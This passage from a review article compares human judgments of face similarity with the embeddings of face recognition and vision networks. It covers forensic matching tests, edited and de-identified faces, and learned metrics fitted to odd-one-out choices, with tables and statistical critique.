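A random change in BFM shape therefore mixes features that strongly affect apparent identity with others that hardly affect it. Removing hair also removes a critical feature, which may make people rely more on shape than they do with photographs. Which features are critical may also depend on the faces. Abudarham and colleagues note that hair and eye colour may not help to distinguish Asian or African faces. Nose shape was not critical in their photographs, but it was among the strongest influences on similarity in *Dynamic presentation in 3D modulates face similarity judgments*.

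Estimates of how much people and networks rely on shape rather than texture, or on the spacing between features rather than the features themselves, still depend on the particular face generators and edits used. The advantage of autoencoders over networks trained to recognize identity has likewise been shown only with fitted weights and mostly frontal faces from one generator.

The weak response of object-trained networks to critical features is better established. It appeared in two architectures, the researchers ruled out pixel differences as the cause, and face training largely removed it, but the evidence comes from one set of 25 white men. In contrast, the object classifier was among the best of the six networks when Guo, Schütt and colleagues pooled their results. Their classifier was a different network, scored at its best layer, but the contrast suggests that a network can order whole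 faces fairly well while underweighting the features that people use to identify someone.

Testing people and networks on the same faces would settle whether they weight facial features the same way. Researchers could change lip thickness, eye colour, mouth height and skin texture one at a time, in steps that people find equally noticeable, and measure how far each step moves the network's embedding of the face. If a network weights the features differently from people, these steps would move the embedding by different distances.

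## Where face recognition systems depart from people: strangers and edited faces

Face recognition systems compare people by the distances between final embeddings, but these distances matched human judgments of the video clips poorly. This mismatch matters in practice because engineers often use the same distances to measure how much an edit has changed a face, or how well it hides who someone is.

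### Twenty pairs from a forensic test

Towler and colleagues compared people and networks on the 2018 proficiency test of the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, which checks whether examiners can handle realistic casework. The test has 20 pairs of front-facing photographs, 13 of the same person and 7 of two different people. In most pairs, the photographs were taken two to eight years apart. Some images came from webcams or photo booths, and others had lost detail when they were scanned or sent over WhatsApp.

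| Group | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic laboratories, each giving one joint answer | 19 | 97.4% |
| Forensic examiners working alone | 16 | 91.0% |
| Super-recognizers | 37 | 88.0% |
| Face recognition networks | 10 | 87.6% |
| Novices (65 police officers and 41 students) | 106 | 76.2% |

Super-recognizers are people with an exceptional natural ability to recognize faces. Examiners learn the job through training and practice. They reported spending an average of 8.7 hours on the test, compared with 1.1 hours for super-recognizers.

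People rated the strength of the evidence on the scale from −5 to 5, while each network gave a similarity score. The researchers calculated Spearman's correlation separately for same-person and different-person pairs, because over all 20 pairs any accurate person would correlate with any accurate network. Both would put most of the same-person pairs above the others. The researchers excluded one super-recognizer from each analysis for giving the same answer to every pair of that type, which left 177 human participants (counting each laboratory as one).

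| Average correlation between | 13 same-person pairs | 7 pairs of different people |
|---|---|---|
| All human participants and networks | 0.27 | −0.19 |
| Examiners and networks | 0.40 | −0.21 |
| Super-recognizers and networks | 0.26 | −0.22 |
| Examiners and super-recognizers | 0.25 | 0.37 |

Human judgments and network scores agreed to some extent on which photographs of the same person looked most alike. For photographs of two different people, the order tended to reverse, and the networks often gave higher similarity scores to the pairs that people found most clearly different. The two groups of human experts still agreed with each other about these pairs. Towler and colleagues conclude that people and networks compute facial similarity in profoundly different ways.

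### How a network can be accurate and still disagree

Accuracy here is the area under the ROC curve, which equals the share of comparisons in which a same-person pair scores higher than a different-people pair. Comparing each of the 13 same-person pairs with each of the 7 different-people pairs gives 91 comparisons, so an accuracy of 87.6 percent means the same-person pair scored higher in about 80 of them.

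Shuffling a network's scores among the seven pairs of strangers would not change its accuracy, but it could change its correlation with people from 1 to −1. The negative correlations are therefore not evidence that the networks are bad at recognition.

These differences between people and networks may even be useful. When Towler and colleagues averaged the answers of human experts with the scores of networks, the combinations were 92 to 99 percent accurate and almost always beat groups of only people or only networks. Averaging helps most when the members make different mistakes, so this result supports the view that people and networks use partly different information. It doesn't show how either ranks strangers' faces by similarity.

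### What seven pairs can establish

Each correlation for different people is calculated from only seven pairs. If a network ranks six of them in the same order as a participant but ranks the pair that looked most different to the participant as the most similar, ρ is 0.25 instead of 1.

For unrelated rankings of seven pairs, ρ has a standard deviation of 1/√6, or 0.41. Averaging over 177 people and 10 networks removes only part of this noise, because they all rank the same pairs and tend to agree with one another. All ten networks learned at least partly from the VGGFace or VGGFace2 photographs. As a rough calculation, take the experts' agreement of 0.37 and assume that the networks agree with one another at 0.5. The average correlation then has a standard deviation of

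√(0.37 × 0.55 / 6) ≈ 0.18

where 0.55 is the networks' agreement adjusted for there being only ten of them. The observed averages of about −0.2 are little more than one standard deviation below zero. They make close agreement on strangers unlikely, but they can't distinguish a negative relationship from none at all.

An examiner's answers on the response scale may reflect confidence about identity rather than how alike two faces look. If two men look very alike but only one has a mole on his cheek, the examiner may answer −5, because the mole is strong evidence that they are different people. A pair that looks less alike may get −1 because one photograph is blurred. A network's similarity scores could therefore match how alike the faces look to the examiner without matching the order of the examiner's answers.

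Parde, Strehle and colleagues (2023), in *Twin Identification over Viewpoint Change*, used many more pairs and found a positive correlation between students' average ratings and the similarity scores of a 101-layer identification network. The 87 students rated 40 pairs of unrelated people, 40 pairs of identical twins and 40 pairs of images of one person, on a scale from "sure they are different" to "sure they are the same". The unrelated people in each pair had the same gender and race and were at most eight years apart in age.

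For unrelated people, the correlation was 0.47 when both faces looked straight ahead and 0.43 when one head turned by 45 degrees. For twins, it was only 0.19 and 0.04, respectively. The network perfectly separated the frontal images of unrelated people from the same-person pairs, so a network can recognize faces accurately even if its agreement with people about strangers is only moderate.

Averaging the ratings raises the correlation by removing much of the disagreement between individuals, but it wouldn't turn a negative correlation into a positive one. The images probably matter more. Parde and colleagues cropped every photograph to the inner face for both people and the network, whereas participants in the forensic test could also compare hairstyles in photographs taken years apart. The forensic test was also meant to be difficult. If its designer chose pairs of strangers that either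 people found similar or software scored as similar, that choice alone could produce a negative correlation, because a pair that people found quite different would have been included only if software scored it as similar.

The evidence for a general reversal is therefore weak. Recognition distance seems to predict moderately well how alike ordinary strangers look, but poorly for strangers who are close lookalikes.

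### Three versions of one photograph

Edited images raise a different problem, because all the versions start from a picture of the same person. In *AlignFace*, Huang, Zhang and Lim (2026) collected judgments of such images in the FACETS dataset. They started with four photographs of each of 120 people (80 White and 40 Asian) and made two edited versions of every photograph. Each edit changed 3 to 15 of 20 attributes by random amounts. The attributes came mostly from Abudarham and Yovel's list of facial features. A diffusion model repainted features such as the eyebrows, a warping program changed spacings and proportions, and another network replaced the hair.

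The result was 480 triplets, each with an original face and two edited ones. Seventy-eight people each completed 120 trials, choosing which edited face was more similar to the original, and the researchers kept 8,880 of the 9,360 ratings. For each computer measure, they counted how often it picked the same face as most people, where guessing would score 50 percent.

| Measure | What it learned from | Agreement with people |
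|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | Photographs without labels | 66% |
| PSNR and SSIM | Nothing (formulas that compare pixels) | 68% and 70% |
| FaceNet | Face photographs labelled by identity | 70% |
| CosFace | Face photographs labelled by identity | 72% |
| MoCo and DINOv2 | Photographs without labels | 72% |
| ArcFace | Face photographs labelled by identity | 75% |
| LPIPS | Labelled photographs and human judgments of distorted images | 75% |
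| CLIP and FLIP | Images with captions (faces only, for FLIP) | 79% |
| DreamSim | Human judgments of general images | 80% |
| AlignFace | FLIP's training, then FACETS judgments | 87% |

FaceNet did no better than SSIM, which compares brightness and contrast in small patches and contains no information about faces. AlignFace scored highest, though not significantly higher than DreamSim, CLIP and FLIP. Huang and colleagues trained AlignFace on 80 percent of the FACETS data, while the other measures had not been adjusted to this task, so comparing CLIP with FaceNet is fairer than comparing either with AlignFace.

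The order of the other measures is tentative. The gaps between their scores are all multiples of 1/76, which suggests that the test had only 76 triplets. In that case, CLIP beat FaceNet by seven triplets, and each score has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

The researchers also dropped triplets on which people were divided, with between 30 and 70 percent choosing the same face. This raises every score. Suppose a quarter of all triplets were like that, and every measure matched the majority on half of them. AlignFace's agreement over all triplets would then be 0.75 × 87 + 0.25 × 50 = 78 percent, and FaceNet's would be 65 percent. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusion may remove the hard cases, which matter to anyone who needs to compare two subtle edits.

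### Which changes people noticed

To find out which attributes mattered, Huang and colleagues fitted a generalized additive model to the choices. Let xₖ be how much more edited face B differs from the original in attribute k than edited face A does. The model is

ln[P(B) / (1 − P(B))] = β + Σ fₖ(xₖ)

where P(B) is the probability that a participant chooses B, and each fₖ is a curve fitted to the data. The curves allow a large change to count for more, or less, than its size would suggest. The researchers fitted one model to judgments of faces from the participant's own ethnic group and another to judgments of the other group, using only White and Asian participants. The table gives each attribute's share of the total importance.

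| Attribute | Own group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Hair length | 20.3% | 7.1% |
| Height of the face relative to its width | 15.9% | 9.8% |
| Forehead height | 10.9% | 8.3% |
| Eye size | 9.7% | 2.8% |
| Eye shape | 4.3% | 7.9% |
| Nose shape | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Skin texture | 1.6% | 8.1% |
| Skin colour | 1.5% | 7.0% |

For faces from their own group, people relied heavily on hair length and the overall proportions of the face. For the other group, they weighted attributes more evenly, and skin mattered far more. The three most important attributes made up 26 percent of the total weight for the other group, compared with 47 percent for their own. The models explained about half of the variation in the choices (R² of 0.52 and 0.48).

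The difference may not be entirely an own-group effect. The study had 35 White and 35 Asian participants, but twice as many White faces as Asian ones. If the triplets came up equally often, White participants supplied about two thirds of the own-group judgments and Asian participants about two thirds of the other-group judgments. If Asian participants paid more attention to skin in all faces, skin would seem to matter more for other-group faces even if nobody treated the two groups of faces differently. Fitting a separate model to each of the four combinations of participant and face would distinguish these explanations.

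If people from different groups weigh the attributes differently, a network that predicts the same distance for everyone can't match all of them equally well.

The weights also differ from Abudarham and Yovel's results for identity, in which lip thickness was critical and face proportions were not. In FACETS, proportions are among the most important attributes and lip thickness accounts for less than 3 percent in either group. The sizes of the edits may explain part of this, since they were not matched for how noticeable they were. FACETS participants also answered a different question, judging how similar the faces looked rather than whose they were.

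### Why the recognition networks did badly on edits

Huang and colleagues suggest that FaceNet, CosFace and ArcFace did worse because they had smaller training sets and weren't trained on images paired with text. Training set size is a poor explanation, because DINOv2 learned from 142 million images and scored the same as CosFace, which learned from about 5 million. CLIP also tied with FLIP, despite training on five times as many image-text pairs.

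CLIP and FLIP, which were trained with text, fit the scores better than all the networks that learned from images alone. Captions often mention hair, age and make-up, which may lead a network to represent them. However, CLIP and FLIP also differ from the recognition networks in architecture and image size. The recognition networks took images of 112 × 112 pixels, while CLIP took images of 224 × 224. Having four times as many pixels could make a small change to the eyes easier to detect.

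The identification task is another possible cause. For a network trained to identify people, a haircut, lipstick or a tan is nuisance variation, like a change in pose or lighting. Many of the FACETS edits resemble such changes, so training may have made the network less sensitive to the differences that people were comparing, including hair length, the most important attribute in own-group judgments.

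Work on image restoration supports this account. *LAFR* (2025) describes a program that repairs damaged photographs of faces. Training it to reduce ArcFace distance made the repaired images worse, which the paper attributes to ArcFace's learned insensitivity to lighting, pose and texture.

*FED-Bench* (2026) provides a more direct comparison, using edits that change a person's expression. Annotators saw the results of two editing programs and chose the one that better preserved the person's identity. ArcFace similarity to the original agreed with the majority 66.1 percent of the time, slightly more often than any other measure, with LPIPS at 65.3 percent. The annotators also judged which result changed the expression by a better amount. Here the researchers measured similarity to a reference photograph with the intended expression, and ArcFace's agreement fell to 55 percent, against 70 percent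 for LPIPS. An embedding that largely ignores expression would produce this pattern.

Recognition networks also do badly when the edit changes the identity, so insensitivity to changes within one person can't be the whole explanation. In *PerFace*, Kumagai, Wöhler and colleagues (2025) swapped the faces of three different people onto one photograph, so that hair and head outline stayed the same. For each triplet of swapped faces, at least three annotators chose which of two faces looked more like the third. On triplets where the annotators all agreed, VGG-Face matched their choice 75.0 percent of the time, FaceNet 71.5 percent and ArcFace 70.1 percent. These scores are close to those on FACETS, even though the faces came from different people.

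Kumagai and colleagues point out that training a network to identify people doesn't teach it how much strangers resemble each other. They also note that the networks had learned only from genuine photographs, whereas swapped faces contain artefacts. After they trained ArcFace further on human choices, it reached 91.7 percent without any text, so a network doesn't need image-text training to do well on such a task.

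FACETS could help separate the explanations. If identification training suppresses changes that occur within one person, the recognition networks should do worst on triplets that differ mainly in hair length, lip colour or skin texture, and better on those that differ in eye shape or jaw width. If small training sets or low resolution are the cause, there is no obvious reason to expect that pattern. Huang and colleagues report the recognition networks' overall agreement but don't break it down by attribute.

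### Measuring edits and privacy by recognition distance

Developers of image generators routinely use these embeddings to check that an edited picture still shows the right person. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026), for instance, uses ArcFace similarity as its main measure of identity. This is a reasonable way to test whether a recognition system would still match the person, but a poor measure of how visible an edit is, since an edit can change the hair or expression considerably and barely change the embedding.

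A program can also get a high identity score by leaving the image unchanged. In *FED-Bench*, DreamOmni2 had one of the highest identity scores among the editing programs, but it made less than half the intended change when it followed detailed instructions. *Meta-LoRA* (2025) notes that an image also scores higher if it copies the pose or gaze of the reference photograph, so the paper compares each generated image with other photographs of the same person.

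Privacy researchers have the opposite aim. They want to move the embedding far enough that nobody can identify the person. Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026), in *Face De-Identification*, define success as preventing both software and human observers from recognizing the person. But *Face anonymization preserving facial expressions and photometric realism* (2026) describes the usual tests as measuring how much a recognition system's accuracy drops and how much the embedding distance increases, and neither test involves a human observer.

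In *How Private is Private?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied 12 methods of disguising faces and gave each a privacy score from 0 to 1, based on how far it moved the embeddings of three recognition networks. Twenty-two people then saw originals beside disguised versions and said whether the two showed the same person. The table covers five of the methods.

| Method | How it disguises a face | Privacy score | "Same person" answers |
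|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Faint noise designed to mislead recognition networks | 0.11 | 100% |
| MI-FGSM | Faint noise designed to mislead recognition networks | 0.13 | 98% |
| DiffAM | Make-up added by a diffusion model | 0.16 | 64% |
| CIAGAN | A newly generated face | 0.45 | 11% |
| TIP-IM | Noise designed to work against unfamiliar networks too | 0.50 | 91% |

TIP-IM and CIAGAN, two methods of disguising faces, have similar privacy scores. With a threshold that wrongly matches one in a thousand pairs of strangers, the recognition networks failed to match at least 93 percent of the faces each method disguised. But people still recognized nearly all of TIP-IM's faces and very few of CIAGAN's.

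Across all 12 methods, the correlation between the privacy score and the share of "same person" answers was −0.55, which was not significant (p = 0.07). Wei and colleagues then separated the methods that add noise from those that generate new image content. Within each family, the methods that defeated the recognition networks most often also misled people most often, with a rank correlation of −1. The researchers conclude that their score ranks methods within a family correctly but doesn't measure privacy from human observers.

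The perfect correlation is less reliable than it sounds because each method got only 44 answers. The five noise methods got 39, 40, 41, 43 and 44 "same person" answers, so one or two different answers could have changed their order. The gap between TIP-IM and CIAGAN is much larger, at 40 answers against 5.

Some developers exploit this difference so that friends can still recognize someone in a shared photograph but software can't. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) tested such a method on pictures of celebrities, and 513 of 564 answers (91 percent) included the right person. These methods aim for a large recognition distance with a small visible change, which would not protect a witness hiding from a neighbour.

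Even the human test in *How Private is Private?* doesn't show whether a neighbour would recognize the witness. Its participants didn't need to know the people in the photographs, and they saw the original beside the disguised version, often with the same pose and clothing. A neighbour has only a memory of the face, but may know it well enough to recognize it in a different photograph. To test this, researchers would have to show disguised photographs, without the originals, to people who know the person.

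## Fitting a network to the judgments

Most comparisons so far used a network's distances unchanged and adjusted only the choice of layer. When those distances match people's judgments poorly, the embedding may lack the information people use, or the distances may give that information the wrong weight. Daube and colleagues' autoencoder had the second problem, since its unweighted distances failed to predict people's ratings but a weighted sum of the same activations succeeded. Researchers can check for this problem by fitting weights to some of the human judgments and testing them on the rest.

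### What new weights can and can't change

Suppose a layer has only two units, one that responds to jaw width and one that responds to eyebrow thickness. The faces in pair A differ mostly in jaw width, and those in pair B mostly in eyebrow thickness.

| Pair | Jaw difference | Eyebrow difference | Squared distance as it stands | Squared distance with weights of 4 and 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 9 + 1 = 10 | 4 × 9 + 0.25 × 1 = 36.25 |
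| B | 1 | 4 | 1 + 16 = 17 | 4 × 1 + 0.25 × 16 = 8 |

Without new weights, the network predicts that B looks more different. If people care mostly about jaws, they will find A more different, and the two new weights can reverse the network's order to match. No weights could help with a pair that differs only in skin colour, because neither unit responds to skin colour, so the distance stays at zero.

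Separate weights for each unit are not always enough to match people's judgments. In pair C, one man has both the wider jaw and the thicker eyebrows (differences of 2 and 2). In pair D, one man has the wider jaw but the thinner eyebrows (2 and −2). People who notice how masculine a face looks may find C more different, because both differences make the same man look more masculine. Squaring removes the minus sign, so C and D get the same distance whatever the two weights are. A third weight, on the product of the two differences, allows the distances to differ.

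The general form of such a learned metric is

d(i, j) = (xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ W (xᵢ − xⱼ)

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the embeddings of two faces and W is a square table of weights. For two units, with differences Δ₁ and Δ₂, this works out as

d = W₁₁Δ₁² + W₂₂Δ₂² + 2W₁₂Δ₁Δ₂

If W₁₁ and W₂₂ are 1 and W₁₂ is 0, d is the ordinary squared distance. Raising W₁₂ to 0.5 makes d equal 12 for pair C and 4 for pair D. Researchers allow only tables that never produce a negative distance. Using such a table is equivalent to rotating the embedding's axes and then stretching or shrinking each new axis, possibly to zero.

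A layer with p units needs p(p + 1)/2 weights, or about 8.4 million for a fully connected layer in VGG-16 with 4,096 units. With that many weights, W could fit the noise in almost any set of ratings. Researchers therefore first reduce the embeddings to fewer dimensions, penalize large weights, and test the fitted metric only on judgments they didn't use to fit it.

### Ratings of 595 photographs

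Ryali and colleagues fitted this kind of metric to their ratings of pairs of neutral faces from the Chicago Face Database. They compared an active appearance model with two versions of VGG-16, one trained on objects and one on faces. The active appearance model used 83 landmarks and the greyscale look of the skin and features, which they condensed to 70 numbers. They condensed the second-to-last layer of VGG-16 to 100 numbers for the object network and 66 for the face network.

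| Representation | Correlation with held-out ratings, unfitted | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Active appearance model | 0.43 | 0.543 |
| VGG-16 trained on faces | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| VGG-16 trained on objects | 0.10 | 0.46 |

Fitting changed the results for the object network most. Its plain distances explained about 1 percent of the variance in the ratings, and its fitted distances explained 21 percent, so a network can contain much relevant information that its plain distances hardly reflect.

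The active appearance model had the highest correlation with human judgments both before and after fitting, but fitting cut its lead over the face-trained network from 0.12 to about 0.01. With about 2,250 test pairs, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.015, so the remaining lead is too small to show which representation is better. The choice of layer may also have lowered VGG-16's correlation, since late convolutional layers often match human judgments better than the fully connected layers after them.

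A clearer difference is how many features each representation needed. To keep the number small, Ryali and colleagues chose W and a constant b to minimize

Σ (rating − d(i, j) − b)² + λ × trace(W)

The trace is the sum of the stretching factors along the rotated axes, so the penalty shrinks many of these factors to zero. On the validation pairs, the active appearance model reached 0.557 with its 8 most important features and 0.561 with 12, the same as with all its features. The face-trained network did much worse with a dozen features and needed many more to catch up. The researchers conclude that people may compare faces on a rather small number of dimensions.

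Race and gender account for a large part of these dimensions. A metric restricted to four axes, one separating men from women and three separating the four racial groups, still reached a correlation of 0.44. That is 81 percent of the full model's correlation, and the restricted metric explained about two thirds as much variance. Ryali and colleagues warn that this result may exaggerate the role of race and gender, because the penalty discards other features that carry overlapping information.

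The fitted value of the constant b was 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the formula predicts a dissimilarity of 0.47 for two copies of the same photograph. The formula must therefore be wrong for nearly identical faces, though these were presumably rare among the rated pairs. The researchers describe a predicted dissimilarity of 0.50 between the average man and the average woman as substantial. If that figure includes the constant, it is only 0.03 above the prediction for identical photographs.

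All three fitted representations predicted the average ratings better than individual raters did. One person's rating correlated at 0.416 with the average of the other people's. The noise ceiling is higher because a single rating is much noisier than a metric fitted to thousands of them. Each pair had about five ratings, and a rough calculation from the 0.416 suggests that a perfect model would correlate with their average at about 0.8, well above what even the best fitted metric achieved.

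The held-out test was also fairly lenient. The researchers held out pairs rather than individual faces, so a typical face in a test pair also appeared in about 60 training pairs.

### Odd-one-out choices for still and moving faces

*Dynamic presentation in 3D modulates face similarity judgments* (2025) reports 323,400 odd-one-out trials from 2,605 people. These trials give a better idea of how much a fitted network can predict. The faces of 50 women and 50 men were reconstructed in 3D from photographs in the Chicago Face Database. One group of participants saw still images and the other saw the heads move. Each possible set of three faces appeared about once in each condition.

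The researchers calculated the similarity of each pair of faces as the share of trials in which neither face was chosen as the odd one out. These similarities correlated at 0.93 between still and moving faces. Each is an average over 98 triples, which removes most of the noise. Single choices were much less predictable. According to *FaceSim*, a notebook of the study's results (Hofmann, 2024), choices for the same triple matched across the two conditions only 48 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. The match rate could be this low even if movement had no effect on people's judgments. If two thirds of people pick the same face and the rest split evenly between the other two, any two people will agree only about half the time.

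The researchers fitted two kinds of model to the choices. The sparse models, VICE and SPoSE, give each face a short list of non-negative numbers learned entirely from the choices. They don't use the images, so they can't predict anything about a new face. The other model, an adapted VGG-Face, takes the image as input. The researchers kept its original weights frozen.

| | Still faces | Moving faces |
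|---|---|---|
| Noise ceiling | 66.3% | 68.7% |
| VICE | 59.3% | 59.3% |
| SPoSE | 59.3% | 59.1% |
| Fitted VGG-Face | 57.0% | 57.8% |

Hofmann expresses VGG-Face's accuracy as 86 and 84 percent of the ceiling. These percentages make the network look better than it was, because guessing alone would reach about half of the ceiling. The fitted network covered about 70 percent of the distance from chance to the ceiling. It was only about two points behind the sparse models, which could place each face wherever the choices required. So for these 100 faces, VGG-Face seems to contain most of the information that such models can extract from the choices.

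The ceiling may be too high. It is based on how strongly people agreed about triples that several of them judged, and some triples were judged by as few as five people. The most popular answer in a small group tends to look more popular than it is. If five people guess at random, the top choice gets 56 percent of the votes on average, not 33 percent.

VGG-Face still matched people's judgments when all the faces were of one gender, so its success did not depend only on separating men from women. On all-female or all-male triples, fitted versions were right 53.5 to 55.7 percent of the time. Even without fitting, distances in its best layers correlated at about 0.44 with people's similarity judgments within each gender, compared with 0.49 across all faces. In the video clips, by contrast, the match disappeared once the people in a group shared gender, age, ethnicity, expression and head direction.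 The Chicago faces in these comparisons shared only gender, so age and ethnicity could still have contributed to the match.

After fitting, the correlation across all faces rose from 0.49 to 0.88. This rise is weaker evidence of improvement than the accuracies in the table, because the similarities come from all the triples, probably including those used for the fitting.

*Dynamic presentation in 3D modulates face similarity judgments* also used the fitted models to identify which facial measurements mattered. The distance between chin and cheeks, the size of the eyes and the shape of the nose mattered most in both conditions. The ratio of the face's width to its height and the length of the upper face mattered more when the heads moved, perhaps because a turning head reveals proportions that are ambiguous in a frontal image.

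These results describe weights in models that predict people's choices, but when measurements vary together, several sets of weights may predict those choices equally well. For example, across all the still faces, unfitted distances in the 3D reconstructions correlated with people's similarities at 0.47 for texture and only 0.26 for shape. Among women's faces alone, both correlated at about 0.15, and among men's, texture correlated at 0.26 and shape at 0.23. Most of texture's apparent importance therefore seems to come from the difference between men's and women's faces.

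People agreed with one another more about moving faces, and the researchers interpret this as a sign that the task was less demanding. The response times don't support this interpretation, since people took slightly longer with moving faces (3.54 seconds against 3.48).

### Different weights for different people

Both studies fitted one set of weights for everybody. Andrews, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *A View From Somewhere*, fitted a separate set for each person. They collected 638,180 odd-one-out judgments of 4,921 photographs from 1,645 people, and trained a network on them from start to finish instead of reweighting an existing one. For person a, the similarity of faces i and j is

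sₐ(i, j) = Σ mₐₖ² xᵢₖ xⱼₖ

where xᵢₖ is face i's value on dimension k and mₐₖ, between 0 and 1, is the importance that person a gives to it. The probability that the person picks face k from the triple i, j, k is

P(k) = exp(sₐ(i, j)) / [exp(sₐ(i, j)) + exp(sₐ(i, k)) + exp(sₐ(j, k))]

so the more alike the other two faces are, the likelier the choice. If the three similarities are 2, 1 and 1, the face outside the most similar pair gets a probability of 58 percent.

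The personal weights carried over to 56 faces that were not in the training set, where the model predicted 61.7 percent of choices. When Andrews and colleagues swapped the weights between people at random, accuracy fell to 52.8 percent. Using one average set of weights for everyone would probably reduce accuracy less. But on new triples of faces from the training set, the personal weights matched or exceeded 65.5 percent, the most that any model making the same prediction for everyone could reach. Some of what a noise ceiling treats as noise is therefore consistent disagreement between people.

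A linear classifier could also predict from the weights which of two nationalities or regional ancestries a person had, with an area under the ROC curve of 86 to 88 percent. People with different backgrounds evidently give different weight to the same facial differences, as the FACETS judgments of edited photographs also suggested. The online workers were not a balanced sample, so the size of this effect in the general population is unknown.

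In *Mapping the representational geometry of subjective face identity discrimination*, Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte (2026) examined individual differences in judgments of identity. They used the diffusion model introduced in *Arc2Face* (2024), which turns an ArcFace embedding into a photorealistic face. This let them choose a point in a recognition network's space and see the corresponding face. They generated lines of faces that changed gradually from each of 240 reference faces. Forty participants judged whether pairs of faces along these lines showed the same person.

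The angle between two embeddings alone captured 76 percent of the explainable variance in the answers. This is a strong result given how poorly ArcFace's final layer matched the arrangements of video clips, but this task suits ArcFace much better. Participants judged identity, which ArcFace was trained to recognize, and the faces on a line range from nearly the same to clearly different. The generator also made the images from the embeddings, so the pairs differed mainly in what ArcFace represents.

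Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte found that the effect of a given angle depended on both the reference face and the direction of change. For example, a change of 25 degrees might make one face look like a different person and leave another recognizable. In a learned metric, W can account for direction by stretching some axes more than others, but it can't account for the reference face because the same W applies everywhere in the space. A complete model would need weights that change from one region to another.

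Participants differed both in how readily they answered "same person" and in their sensitivity to particular faces. A model that gave each participant their own pattern of sensitivity predicted the answers significantly better than one that varied only their overall strictness. Two people may therefore be equally strict on average but consistently disagree about which changes make a face look like a different person.

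### Why the best-fitting network can be the wrong one

Fitted weights are useful for prediction, as in AlignFace, a fitted measure for comparing edited photographs. There is also a scientific argument for fitting. Even a network that processes faces as people do is unlikely to arrive at exactly human weights, and people differ from one another anyway, so a test without fitting might reject it for a trivial reason.

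Fitted accuracy can mislead researchers who use it to decide which network resembles people. For example, a second network could have the same two units as the earlier layer, but respond twice as strongly to the jaw and half as strongly to the eyebrows. Its squared distances are 36.25 for pair A and 8 for pair B, so it orders the pairs as people do before any fitting, whereas the first network gets the order wrong. After fitting, both networks give the same distances and the same score. The fitting improves the first network's predictions by removing the difference that the experiment was meant to detect. With enough data, this happens whenever each embedding can be turned into the other by rotating, stretching or mixing its axes.

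Avitan and Golan measured how often the problem arises with realistic networks and data. They used 4.5 million odd-one-out judgments of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, and 20 vision models with various architectures and training tasks. The procedure extends the model recovery used for the face networks by adding a fitting step:

1. Fit a full table of weights for each model to the human judgments.
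2. Adjust the randomness of each fitted model's choices until they are as inconsistent as people's.
3. Pick one fitted model and let it make simulated choices.
4. Discard the fitted weights, and fit all 20 models from scratch to the simulated choices.
5. Score the models on simulated choices about new images, and check whether the one that generated the data comes first.

With a few thousand training choices, the right model ranked first in fewer than 20 percent of simulations, compared with 5 percent for guessing. With about 100,000 choices, it ranked first in fewer than half, and even with 4.2 million, it did so in fewer than 80 percent.

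The models have different numbers of units, and so different numbers of weights to fit. Avitan and Golan ruled this out as the main cause of poor recovery by reducing every embedding to 500 numbers, which didn't help. They also added ten models and checked only whether the winner was of the right general type. It had the right type of training (supervised, unsupervised or on images with text) 73.7 percent of the time, and the right type of architecture (convolutional network or transformer) 70.3 percent of the time, although there were only two types of architecture. A study that fits its networks could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about training objectives even with millions of judgments.

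The errors were systematic. One model, a version of CLIP, often won on data that other models had generated. Models whose distances had changed a lot in the first fitting tended to lose on their own data, probably because the fitting penalizes departures from a model's original distances. A model that starts far from the human judgments must change a lot to reproduce its own simulated choices, and a competitor that starts closer can reproduce those choices with less data.

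Testing on new images protects against weights that fit only noise, but two wrong models with well-fitted weights can still both generalize to new images. On the human data, each increase in the number of adjustable weights raised the models' accuracy. With the full table, several models came close to the noise ceiling, and none was significantly better than all the others. In the simulations, the same increase in adjustable weights made the right model harder to identify.

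The active appearance model's tiny lead after fitting on the 595 photographs is weak evidence that people compare faces as it does. The unfitted scores separate the three representations much better, but they also penalize a network for a difference in weighting that may not matter. Neither set of scores is sufficient alone.

Avitan and Golan suggest three solutions: choosing images that make the models disagree, using more restricted kinds of fitting, and training networks so that human-like distances emerge without fitting. Controversial pairs of faces are an example of the first.

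### Do fitted weights carry over?

A fitted metric is of little interest if it works only for the images and task it was fitted to. In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) tested whether this was so for objects. They fitted weights to 1.46 million odd-one-out choices, then applied them unchanged to two other sets of photographs, of 118 and 144 images, which different people had judged by arranging them on a screen. The weights substantially improved the match on both sets, so they must have captured something general about how people compare objects.

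This result is compatible with the failures of model recovery. Weights can generalize for many networks at once, and then we can't use generalization to tell which network is right. In Muttenthaler and colleagues' results, fitting reduced the differences between networks with different training objectives, but networks that did better with plain distances still tended to do better after fitting (a rank correlation of 0.77). Even after fitting, the best networks predicted 60 to 61.5 percent of choices, below VICE's 64 percent and the ceiling of 67 percent.

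The argument about reweighted axes applies to faces too, since it makes no assumption about what the images show. The recovery rates may not be the same for faces, however, because they depend on the 20 models and on the noise in the object judgments. Face studies usually compare fewer networks and fit fewer weights, which should make the right network easier to find, but they also have far less data. The odd-one-out study has 161,700 choices in each condition, close to the number at which the right network was still recovered less than half the time for objects.

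Faces also differ from one another in subtler ways than objects do. Many object judgments depend on broad categories such as animals and food, which most networks represent well. Faces of the same gender, age and ethnicity don't divide into such categories. Networks might therefore disagree more about them, which would help to identify the one that best matches human judgments, or they might all lack the information that people use.

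There is less evidence that fitted weights carry over from one kind of face to another. Andrews and colleagues' 56 new faces came from the same photograph collection as the training faces, and people judged them in the same task. A harder test would be to fit the weights on front-facing photographs and apply them to turned heads. Front-facing photographs barely differ in pose, so little in them would cause the fitting to shrink the axes that represent pose. A metric that predicts people's judgments of these photographs well could therefore fail on turned heads.
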